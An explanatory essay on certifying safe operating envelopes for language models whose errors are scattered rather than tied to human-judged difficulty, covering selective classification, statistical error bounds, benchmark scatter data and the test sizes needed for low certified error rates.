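# Can a safe operating envelope be certified for AI systems whose errors do not follow difficulty?

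## What would a certified operating envelope be?

An operating envelope is a set of inputs that comes with a promise that a system will rarely err on them. Engineers treat most dangerous machines this way, approving an aircraft or a braking system only for stated conditions. The idea applies naturally to artificial intelligence, and in particular to large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary words. A hospital or a bank could often use a language model that is sometimes wrong, as long as it knew where the model is right and used it only there.

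An operating envelope that gives the system the easy cases and people the hard ones works if the system fails where people would. Difficulty here means how likely people are to fail an item, or expect to fail it. Language models have also failed on items that people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, describe models that can add fifty-digit numbers but get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. In the models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, they found almost no level of difficulty low enough to be free of errors. If easy cases are not safe, it is unclear what anyone can still guarantee, and the answer depends on what exactly a certificate would claim.

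### The parts of an envelope

A certifiable operating envelope has a test for whether an input belongs to it, a bound on the error rate inside it, and a stated level of confidence in that bound, along with the assumptions behind it. A certificate is a statement that the error rate inside the envelope is below a target, with that confidence and under those assumptions.

The membership test has to run before anyone knows the correct answer. This rules out the ideal envelope, which would contain exactly the inputs on which the model is correct. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls this set the model's scope, and defines the perfect monitor as a component that accepts every input in it and rejects all others. The error rate inside the scope is zero by definition, but checking whether an input belongs there requires the correct answer,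 and anyone who has that answer does not need the model. A usable test has to rely on things one can observe at the time, such as the subject of a question, the weather on a road, or perhaps how confident the model seems.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a simple membership test. The component estimates a helicopter's weight from 25 successive readings of its flight parameters, and it must also output a flag that is true if the readings lie inside the approved domain and false otherwise. The designers may draw that domain more narrowly than the sensors' full range because they have too little data for some region or the model performs badly there. Safety engineers call the written version of such an envelope an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions for which the makers designed the system. In the driving definition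 that *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, these include restrictions on place and time of day. The practice of defining an envelope has not spread far beyond vehicles. Most assessments of algorithms audit general properties of a system and ignore its operational envelope, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026).

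Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the bound and the confidence an exact form. They pair a classifier f with a selection function g, which assigns each input x either 1 or 0. If g(x) = 1 the system outputs f(x), and if g(x) = 0 it outputs "don't know". Declining in this way, or passing the case to a person or another system, is abstention. The error rate that matters is the one among the inputs the system answers:

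R(f, g) = P(f(x) is wrong and g(x) = 1) / P(g(x) = 1)

The denominator is the answer rate, the fraction of inputs that get an answer at all. (An envelope that admits almost nothing is easy to make safe, so a bound means little without its answer rate.) The user picks a target r* and a small number δ, and the method has to choose g so that

Pr(R(f, g) > r*) < δ

With r* at 2%, one answer in fifty may be wrong even when the guarantee holds. δ is the chance that the true error rate is above r* because the sample used to choose g happened to contain too few of the system's errors. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2% with probability 99.9% for a model that answered almost 60% of inputs. They counted an answer as wrong if the right label was missing from the model's five best guesses.

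Such a sample is a calibration set, a group of labelled cases kept out of training and used to compute a threshold or a bound. It is informative about future cases only if they resemble it. The usual way to make this precise is to assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new cases together would not change their joint probabilities. As *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out, this is weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next. Even so, exchangeability is a strong assumption to make about future cases such as next year's customers.

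A certificate can fail because its assumptions don't hold, even when its estimates are accurate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs. A sampling test then computes an upper bound on the failure rate. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the domain, so a monitor has to flag them while the system runs. The test assumes that when the input is randomly disturbed, the model's confidence in its best wrong answer follows a normal distribution. This assumption often fails for language models when the disturbances are single-character typos. In one such trial, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures, but Levy and Perl accept that there is no formal guarantee without the normal distribution.

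A guarantee also depends on which inputs it averages over. A marginal guarantee holds on average over all inputs from one distribution, while a conditional guarantee holds within a given subgroup or for a given input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for the effect of a drug. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Marginal guarantees are fairly easy to obtain, but useful guarantees for every single input are impossible without assumptions about the data. An envelope's guarantee falls between the two. It is conditional because it covers only one part of all possible inputs, but it is marginal within that part, so the system may do much worse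 than the stated rate on some inputs inside the envelope.

### Two systems with 200 errors each

Suppose two systems, one graded and one even, each make 200 errors on the same 10,000 inputs, an error rate of 2%, and people have ranked the inputs from easiest to hardest. The graded system makes 180 of its errors on the hardest 1,000 inputs. Excluding those inputs leaves 20 errors in 9,000, or 0.22%. The even system errs at the same rate all along the ranking, so the hardest 1,000 inputs contain only 20 of its errors. Excluding those inputs leaves 180 errors in 9,000, which is still 2%. Excluding the harder half would leave 100 errors in 5,000, also 2%.

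More generally, let r be the overall error rate, and let an exclusion remove a share x of the inputs and a share c of the errors. The rate inside becomes

r(1 − c) / (1 − x)

For the graded system, this is 0.02 × 0.1 / 0.9. Exclusion helps only if c is larger than x. For the even system, c equals x wherever one cuts the ranking, so exclusion only lowers the answer rate.

The 0.22% and 2% error rates come from a sample, so the certified bound for each has to be higher. If the test cases are independent, 20 errors in 9,000 cases support a bound of about 0.32% at 95% confidence, and 180 errors support a bound of about 2.3%. The tester must also have fixed the envelope's boundary before looking at the errors, or check it on new cases.

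A system that performs better on average can still have a worse operating envelope. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare a driving system that always detects pedestrians by day and predictably fails at night with one that performs better overall but fails at random. They judge the first system safer because its driver knows when to take over.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model of uneven reliability to show how much a membership test can be worth. It describes a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, with the long spans being dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on long spans, so the average a walker experiences is 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate 6 metres and cannot see the pylons should stay off the bridge. A user who can see them gets some value from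 it by taking the short spans and declining the long ones. Difficulty shows where the pylons are for the graded system but not for the even system, so a user who relies on difficulty with the even system is in the same position as one who cannot see the pylons.

### What "scattered" can mean

The even system's errors are scattered across easy and hard items, and errors on similar items predict them poorly. At least three explanations are consistent with the 180 errors in 9,000, and they lead to different answers about what one could certify.

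Errors may be equally likely on every input, with a 2% risk each time someone submits one. Every region of the input space then has an error rate of 2%. A marginal guarantee is therefore also a conditional one, and neither a change in the mix of cases nor a deliberate choice of inputs can alter the rate. If 2% is tolerable, the envelope is the whole input space. If it is not, there is no envelope, because no boundary can enclose a region with a lower rate. Lowering the rate requires changing the system. One could run it three times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong about 0.12% of the time (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³) if errors in separate runs were independent, but that is a strong assumption for one model run three times on the same question.

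Now suppose that the system always gives the same answer to the same input, and that 2% of inputs are fixed holes, which always fail and are scattered among others that look just like them. A random sample gives the same count of failures as before, and a marginal certificate at 2.3% is still valid. But the error rate for any given input is now either zero or 100%, and anyone who finds a hole can submit it again and again. A firm whose software generates the same request every morning may also have landed on a hole by bad luck, and a low average error rate across other people's requests does not help it. One can therefore certify such a system for inputs drawn at random, but not against someone searching for holes. Levy and Perl's certificate has the same limit, since it covers random failures but does not cover deliberate attacks.

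In a small enough domain, one can test every case. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) defines a model's Zero-Error Horizon as the largest problem size up to which it answers every instance correctly. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 but failed on 127 × 82. It also correctly identified whether the number of 1s was odd or even in every binary string of up to four digits, but failed on 11000.

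Random errors keep such an envelope very small. A model with 99% accuracy and random errors would fail, on average, one of the 100 products of numbers up to 10, and its chance of getting all 400 products up to 20 right is under 2%. The envelope can be larger if the errors follow a pattern, such as carrying mistakes that become common only with larger numbers. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 both scored 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42. Even an exhaustive check holds only for the exact wording tested. A smaller Qwen2.5 model had a horizon of 15 under one prompt and made errors at size 13 under another. An exhaustive check is also impossible for a model that answers lawyers' questions, because nobody can list them all.

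The remaining possibility is that the errors follow a pattern, but not one that people perceive as difficulty. Suppose that 180 of the even system's 200 errors fall on the 1,000 inputs that contain a picture of overlapping objects, and that these inputs are spread evenly through the difficulty ranking. Sorting by difficulty would not separate out the errors, but excluding the inputs with overlapping objects would leave 20 errors in the other 9,000, giving the even system as good an envelope as the graded one. Whether anyone can certify such an envelope may therefore depend on finding a different membership test, and the answer may change when someone thinks of a better one.

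Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that uncertainty about language models that looks like pure chance can turn out to be ignorance once someone discovers the pattern. They train assessors, small models that predict from a prompt alone whether a language model will succeed on it, and measure what share of prompts an assessor can accept at a given error tolerance. They call that share the predictably valid region. It is effectively an operating envelope, though as measured it lacks a confidence statement. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates each task on 18 scales of what it demands and uses the ratings to predict success on unseen tasks. A pattern found by searching through errors needs a fresh calibration set, since any 200 errors will have something in common by chance. The pattern may also apply to only one model. Guérin and colleagues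 note that a different network will likely have a different scope, and the best monitor for it will differ too.

A tester who runs each input once cannot tell whether every input has the same chance of failing or certain inputs always fail. Running the same inputs again separates the two, because chance failures would fall on different inputs each time, while fixed ones would recur. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, ran 18 models six times on each of 544 elementary prompts. Roughly half of the shortfall from full reliability came from prompts that failed on only some runs, and half from prompts that failed on all six. The errors were also heavily concentrated in visual perception, the kind of task on which the human participants did best.

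## Do language-model errors follow human difficulty?

The first evidence that language models err on easy items came from Zhou and colleagues' study with the fifty-digit additions, published in *Nature* in September 2024. They tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which a community of scientists built in the open. Each model answered five sets of questions, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and the reformatting of information, in 15 wordings. The researchers also ran two studies with people. In one, participants judged how hard the questions were, and in the other they checked whether the models' answers were right.

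On average, the models tended to be less accurate on tasks that people consider difficult, as Yael Moros-Daval, who co-wrote the study, explains in the Universitat Politècnica de València press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. Excluding the hardest questions from an operating envelope therefore lowers the error rate, but no amount of exclusion brings it to zero. GPT-4 came closest to zero errors, on the easiest science questions.

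A certificate does not require an error-free zone. A certificate with a 2% error target could cover a region of easy questions where the model errs 1% of the time. A safe operating envelope may therefore exist even without an error-free zone, but certifying it requires measuring the error rate on easy questions rather than assuming it is zero.

Newer models' errors matched people's expectations less well than older models' errors did. Moros-Daval (2025) recalls in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* that early models failed sums like "20 + 183" so predictably that no one trusted them as calculators. Later models improved mainly on hard items. They also largely stopped declining to answer. GPT-4 almost never refused a question, and models did not decline more often as the questions got harder, so users could no longer infer anything from the fact that a model had answered.

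Human checking did not make up for the models' errors. Participants misjudged between 10 and 40 percent of the answers they checked, according to Futurism. They were reliable only on easy additions and on anagrams, where checking an answer takes much less work than finding it.

### Objections and a reply

Several outside researchers commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner thought it was well done but doubted that many people use language models for anagrams, additions or geographical facts, which are particularly difficult for them. Josep Curto noted that the human participants were not experts. Pablo Haya noted that the journal had received the paper in June 2023, so the models were old by publication. He tried the published examples on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons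 at length before answering, and found that it did much better on the problems GPT-4 had failed.

The objection about non-experts is the weakest, since most people who would have to judge difficulty in practice are not experts either. Kaltenbrunner's point limits how often an ordinary user would meet these errors, but it does not make difficulty a sound general test of whether a task falls inside the safe envelope. If the test fails for addition, someone has to show that it works for contracts or prescriptions. Haya's objection is more serious, because a minimum error rate that falls with each generation of models might soon stop mattering.

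Zhou and colleagues responded to the concern that the models in their study were old with dozens of examples from newer ones. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Such pairs show that newer models can still fail an easy task while solving a harder one. They don't show how often this happens, because a model that fails one easy anagram in ten and a model that fails one in ten thousand could each produce such a pair.

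### Errors that survived a better answer key

Another possibility is that the apparent errors on easy items come from mistakes in the answer key. Developers usually retire a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, once models score around 90% to 95% on it, and attribute the remaining errors to such mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested this assumption on questions from 15 such benchmarks, ranging from one-step arithmetic to reading comprehension. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers in the key or removed faulty questions.

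Much of the suspicion was justified. They discarded 662 of 3,662 questions, and more than half of those came from a single set of questions about photographs. One arithmetic problem mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty. For most of the benchmarks, bad questions or errors in the answer key explained more than half of the apparent failures. Certification has the same problem, because nobody can establish a 1% error rate with an answer key that is wrong 5% of the time.

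But on most of the cleaned sets, every model available in January 2025 still made at least one real error. One question described someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", and most models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. Vendrow and colleagues also found a pattern in some of the errors. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the earlier event more than 85% of the time. Sorting questions by difficulty would miss that pattern, but a simple rule could exclude it.

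One definition of a model's reliability frontier is the hardest benchmark it can pass without an error. This makes sense if errors begin at some level of difficulty and increase from there. But if errors are scattered across difficulty levels, a model that passes a harder benchmark may still fail an easier one, and the frontier depends partly on which questions each benchmark happens to include.

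### How scattered the errors are now

The best current evidence is *Humanity's First Exam*, from November 2026. Kelly and colleagues arranged its 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants, which change names, order or layout but need the same skill and logic. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its seed. A typical seed took a person about a minute.

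OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. It scored 92.4% on the stricter measure, which is the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four runs each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

If all 16 runs in a family were independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get all 16 right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). The actual figure is 92.4%, so failures must repeat on the same prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra gets all four runs of the same prompt right 97.5% of the time. If runs of the same prompt can be related but the four prompts in a family are independent, it would get the whole family right about 90.4% of the time (0.975^4), which is close to the actual figure. The table gives the same comparison for other models, and its two middle columns are calculated from the scores that Kelly and colleagues report.

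| Model | Single-try accuracy | Family score if all 16 runs were independent | Family score if only the four prompts were independent | Actual family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70.1% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 64.5% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 48.7% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 33.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 25.6% |

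For the stronger models, a failure on one prompt does rather little to predict failure on very similar prompts. Among the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the four-prompt families with any failure had failures on just one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six runs.

"Rather little" is not nothing. Kelly and colleagues put the correlation within families at 0.09 to 0.20 for those twelve models. If p is the failure rate and ρ is the correlation between two prompts' pass-or-fail results, the chance that a prompt fails, given that its sibling failed, is

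p + ρ(1 − p)

A model that fails 6% of prompts will fail between about 15% and 25% of the siblings of failed prompts. That is two to four times its failure rate on prompts picked at random, but it will still probably succeed on any given sibling.

Suppose a tester draws an envelope by trying one prompt from each family and excluding the whole family if the model fails that prompt. This removes 6% of the remaining prompts and, by the same formula, 15% to 25% of the errors on them. The error rate inside the envelope falls from 6% to about 5%. Excluding the family of every known failure is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves most of the errors inside the envelope.

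### Fixed holes and bad luck

Models differ in whether these failures recur on the same prompts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the average chance of at least one failure in four runs of a prompt is 2.5%, and the average chance that all four runs fail is 2.1%. Nearly all of its failures are therefore consistent, and they fall on about a dozen prompts. GPT-6.2 Sol has almost the same accuracy, but its corresponding figures are 4.2% and 1.6%, so many of its failures are intermittent.

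Longer reasoning appears to reduce GPT-6.2 Astra's occasional failures but not its consistent ones. The chance of at least one failure in four runs was 9.3% at low effort and 2.5% at the highest setting, while the chance that all four runs fail was 2.1% at both. The numbers are small, and other models show the effect less clearly. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the paper's conclusion that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of ability. The evidence for that conclusion is that the best models nearly always succeed at least once somewhere in a family of prompts, but a model can do that and still fail one of the four prompts every time.

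Different models also tend to fail on the same prompts. In families where at least three of the 18 models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had landed on a prompt at random. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts together. A bad answer key probably doesn't explain this, because the team had checked that family by hand, and another model that audited the wrong answers flagged only 3% as possibly right.

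Shared holes make one model less useful for checking another, because the second is more likely than usual to be wrong when the first is. They are also mildly encouraging, because if 15 models from three companies fail on the same prompt, something about the prompt is probably causing the failure, and a membership test could in principle look for it. In most cases, though, nobody knows what that feature is, and the near-twin prompts, which people would consider equivalent, don't have it.

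### Easy for people, hard for models

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues also sorted the prompts into subcategories, such as object counting and logical deduction, to compare models with people. Across the 19 subcategories with enough questions, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the tasks models did worst on.

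A negative correlation would be worse than the even system's 2% error rate at every level of difficulty, because it would mean that sending the hard cases to people and the easy ones to the model gets the division of labour backwards. But this correlation describes differences between kinds of task, and part of it may come from how the questions were chosen. Every candidate prompt had to make at least one of five models fail. Where models are strong, as in logical deduction, a writer would have needed a more intricate puzzle to make one fail, and intricate puzzles are harder for people too. The human and model scores also come from partly different sets of prompts, so only the order of the subcategories is comparable.

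Within the final set, human difficulty did not help predict model errors. Models averaged 89% on the seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on those that three of four had solved. This is a weak test, because the set already excluded everything harder and one person's slip is enough to move a seed from one group to the other. In practice, though, someone who has already restricted a model to tasks that nearly everyone can do cannot use human difficulty to find the remaining errors.

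People also make scattered errors. One person working without tools got 90.8% of the final seeds right, and a reviewer attributed all the misses to the person rather than the questions. A typical slip was omitting a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. GPT-6.2 Astra made fewer mistakes across the whole benchmark than the person made on these seeds. But colleagues know roughly which tasks a person is likely to slip on and double-check those, whereas users lack comparable knowledge about models.

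The models' errors do depend on whether a task involves looking at a picture, which is a visible feature of the task. About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. GPT-6.2 Astra completed about 97% of the text-only families without an error, and about 89% of the families with images. Extra reasoning also helped far less with pictures. On Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the family score from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision tasks.

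"No images" is therefore a usable membership test. Images appear in 58% of the prompts and account for at least 73% of the wrong answers, so by the formula for exclusion, the error rate falls to at most 0.27 / 0.42, or about 64% of what it was. That is a real gain, but it excludes more than half the inputs. A narrower test would exclude fewer inputs but also remove fewer errors. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, for instance, play a part in only 16% of the failures. Some of the errors that remain in text also have a recognisable cause, as when a model gives the textbook answer to a famous riddle after someone has changed a key detail.

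### What the selection of prompts does to these numbers

These figures do not measure error rates in ordinary use. The authors looked for questions that models got wrong and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it. Most of the 18 models came out after this process had finished, so the questions were not chosen to target them, but still come from areas where models are weak. A model that errs on 2.2% of these prompts will presumably err less often on everyday requests, such as help drafting emails.

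The selection exaggerates how often models fail on easy tasks, but it probably does not create the scatter. Ordinary requests would include many more families in which the model never fails. Adding those would lower the overall error rate, but in the families with failures, the sibling of a failed prompt would still fail about 15% to 25% of the time. A known failure would therefore be a much stronger warning relative to the base rate. Excluding every family with a known failure would rule out almost none of the inputs, but it would still remove only 15% to 25% of the errors.

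People often call this a "jagged frontier". Kelly and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others on consultants' productivity with AI, and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remarks on "jagged intelligence" in 2024. The term describes a boundary around what a model can do that includes some very complex tasks and excludes some trivial ones. It is slightly misleading for certification, because even a very jagged boundary can be mapped, and an envelope could follow it exactly. A model that solves three of four near-identical prompts every time and fails the fourth is failing at points well inside the boundary, which mapping the boundary would not reveal.

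### Why success still falls with task length

Against this stands a large body of evidence in which difficulty works rather well. METR, a research non-profit, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, where the length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results. In its standard form, the probability p of success on a task that takes a person time t satisfies

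log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is the amount by which the log-odds drop each time the task doubles in length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted probability of success is one half.

These horizons have grown fast. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

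The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how difficult they find it, since a long job may be tedious without being hard. It is close enough for this comparison, and it does predict AI failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, without assuming a linear relationship with human time, and found that human time tracks this difficulty well overall.

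For tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the relationship is nearly flat. A 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 3-minute one, whereas a 5-hour task is much more difficult than a 30-minute one. Lowering an envelope's limit from 25 minutes to 5 would therefore make it very little safer.

The statistical model that Nguyen and Fithian use is also a compact way to see how a trend and scatter can coexist. They write the difficulty of a task for AI as

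θ = f(log₂ t) + ξ + ε

Here f is the part that depends on human time, ξ is a shift shared by a family of related tasks, and ε is a shift specific to one task. Zhou et al. and METR both find that f rises with human time. The near-twins in *Humanity's First Exam* have almost the same f, so the differences between them have to come from something like ε. f accounts for most of the variation when tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, but it is almost constant among tasks that all take about a minute, where most of the remaining variation comes from ε.

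METR's own data show a lot of this variation among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is around GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length predicts the average success rate, but not which of these three groups a given task belongs to.

There is some evidence that the mixed group matters more as tasks get longer. *The Hot Mess of AI* separates a model's errors into a part that recurs every time and a part that varies between runs. The varying part grew as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. This partly conflicts with the result for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose unsteady failures mostly disappeared at higher effort. The two comparisons differ, though, because a model that sets its own effort usually spends longest on the tasks it finds hardest, while Kelly and colleagues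 raised the effort on the same easy prompts.

A safe operating envelope would most need time horizons at high success rates, where they are least informative. A 50% success rate is too low for a safety target, and even the 80% horizon that METR reports allows one failure in five. METR declines to give a 99% horizon because it would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

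Extending the fitted curve down to short tasks does not give the answer either. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of one 40-hour week and its log-odds of success rise by 0.6 each time the task halves in length. A one-minute task is about 11.2 halvings away, so the log-odds there are about 6.7 and the predicted error rate is 0.12%. On the one-minute tasks of *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra was wrong or gave no answer 3.2% of the time. Those tasks are of a different kind and were picked to be troublesome, and the 0.6 is only an illustration. But the curve would predict a tiny error rate in any case, because its formula forces the rate towards zero as tasks get shorter.

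To allow for scattered errors one has to put them in. If a fraction s of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, the probability of success becomes

p = (1 − s) / (1 + e^−(α − β log₂ t))

With s at 2%, success at the old time horizon drops from 50% to 49%, too small a change to detect in a set of 228 tasks. On very short tasks, success levels off at 98%, however capable the agent is. Both bodies of evidence fit this formula. Excluding long or difficult tasks lowers the error rate towards s, but no further. Lowering it more requires another way to recognise the bad inputs, perhaps a feature such as the presence of an image, the model's own estimate of difficulty, or a predictor trained on its past failures. Because s barely affects results on hard tasks, measuring it requires testing a great many easy ones.

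## How much testing does a low error rate require?

The number of easy tasks a tester needs depends on the target error rate, not on where the errors lie. The graded system and the even system each err on 2% of inputs, so a random sample of 500 inputs will contain about ten errors for either one. Testers can therefore bound the average error rate even when errors are scattered, as long as they draw test cases at random from the mix of inputs the system will receive in use.

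The simplest bound comes from a test without errors. If a system errs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it gets n independent random inputs all right is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Showing an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 trials without an error, and 0.1% takes 2,995. Showing a rate of at most one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. The 95% confidence level means that a system with an error rate above p would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this system's error rate is below p is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

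The trials have to be independent, which affects what counts as one trial. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests whether a system built on a language model can read every event in texts of about 43,700 events each. Errors within one text may be related, so each whole text is one trial, and a single misread event fails it. The 299 texts therefore count as 299 trials rather than 13 million. With no failures, the certified success rate is just over 99%. One failure would lower it to 98.4%, and a test that allows one failure needs 473 texts to certify 99%.

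### When the test contains errors

Most tests contain some errors, and the standard tool for them is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, describe it as the largest error rate consistent with the errors observed. For E errors in n trials, it is the rate u at which E or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to E) C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

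C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With E = 0, the formula reduces to the one for a clean test.

Suppose a system makes 3 errors in 3,000 trials, an observed rate of 0.1%. If its true rate were 0.2%, it would still make three or fewer errors about 15% of the time, so the test cannot rule out 0.2%. That chance falls to 5% at a true rate of about 0.26%, which is the bound. The certified rate is more than twice the observed one, and the gap narrows only slowly as the test grows:

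| Errors in the test | Trials needed to certify 0.1% | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 0.021% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 0.039% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 0.059% |
| 100 | about 118,000 | 0.085% |

Simpler approximations are unsafe here. The usual textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, has zero width when a test has no errors, so ten trials without an error would be enough to certify a system as perfect. *CORE-RL* (2026), which bounds how often a trained control policy fails, uses the exact method for this reason. *Lumos* (2025) applies the same method to language models, drawing random prompts from a stated distribution because nobody can test every possible prompt. The resulting bound holds only for that distribution.

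A system also has to be much better than its target to have a fair chance of passing. With a true error rate of 0.05%, half the target, it would complete 2,995 trials without an error only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would do so 74% of the time.

### What scatter costs

The bound on the average error rate only weakly limits the error rate in any one part of the envelope. Suppose the inputs fall into 50 equally common regions, such as 50 kinds of legal question. An error-free test of 2,995 random inputs includes about 60 from each region, and 60 error-free trials show only that the error rate in that region is below 4.9%. If the other 49 regions had no errors, one region could have an error rate of almost 5% while the overall average stayed under 0.1%.

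If errors followed difficulty, a good result in a hard region would also be evidence about the easier ones. If results in one region are no evidence about the next, each of the 50 regions needs its own 2,995 clean trials, or about 150,000 in total. Each test would still have up to a 5% chance of certifying a region whose error rate is too high. Having 95% confidence in all 50 certificates together means lowering that chance to 0.1% per region, which raises the requirement to 6,905 clean trials per region, or about 345,000 in total.

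A real system would rarely pass such a test without errors. One with a true error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the allowed rate, would make about 15 errors in 150,000 trials. A realistic plan has to allow for some errors, so it needs even more trials.

Priye and colleagues calculate how many answered cases are needed for a looser target. They assume a system that may err on up to 10% of the cases it answers and actually errs on 5%, and they want an 80% chance of obtaining each certificate. One group needs 179 answered cases, while 50 groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, the 50 groups need 13,407 each. Certifying many groups takes many cases mainly because each group needs its own. The number of cases per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows very fast as the true error rate approaches the target. Merging groups reduces the number of cases needed,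 but the merged certificate is again only an average over its members. Conformal prediction, another way of getting guarantees from a calibration set, has the same difficulty because its standard guarantee is also an average.

Regions can share evidence if the tester assumes some kind of smoothness, meaning that similar inputs behave alike. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) state such an assumption explicitly in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the input space into cells small enough that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. One labelled example then gives the correct label for the whole cell, so a computer can test the model on any number of random points in it. The method assumes smoothness in the correct answers, which is safer than assuming it in the model's errors.

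In Dong and colleagues' worked example, the inputs are points on a square. Points with different labels are at least about 0.004 of the square's side apart, so the square is divided into 250 × 250 cells. Many cells contain no labelled example. For those, they choose the label by a vote among the model's own predictions, assuming that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so they describe each image by a smaller set of features. Language is harder still, because adding the word "not" changes a sentence very little but can reverse the right answer.

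In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation ρ between near-identical prompts in the same family was only 0.09 to 0.20. By the standard formula for correlated samples, a family of four such prompts is worth 4 / (1 + 3ρ) independent ones, or between 2.5 and 3.1. At least for measuring the average, near-copies therefore provide most of the information that fresh questions would.

### Billions of hours and millions of miles

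Safety engineers encountered the 3/p rule decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is reasonable. The requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

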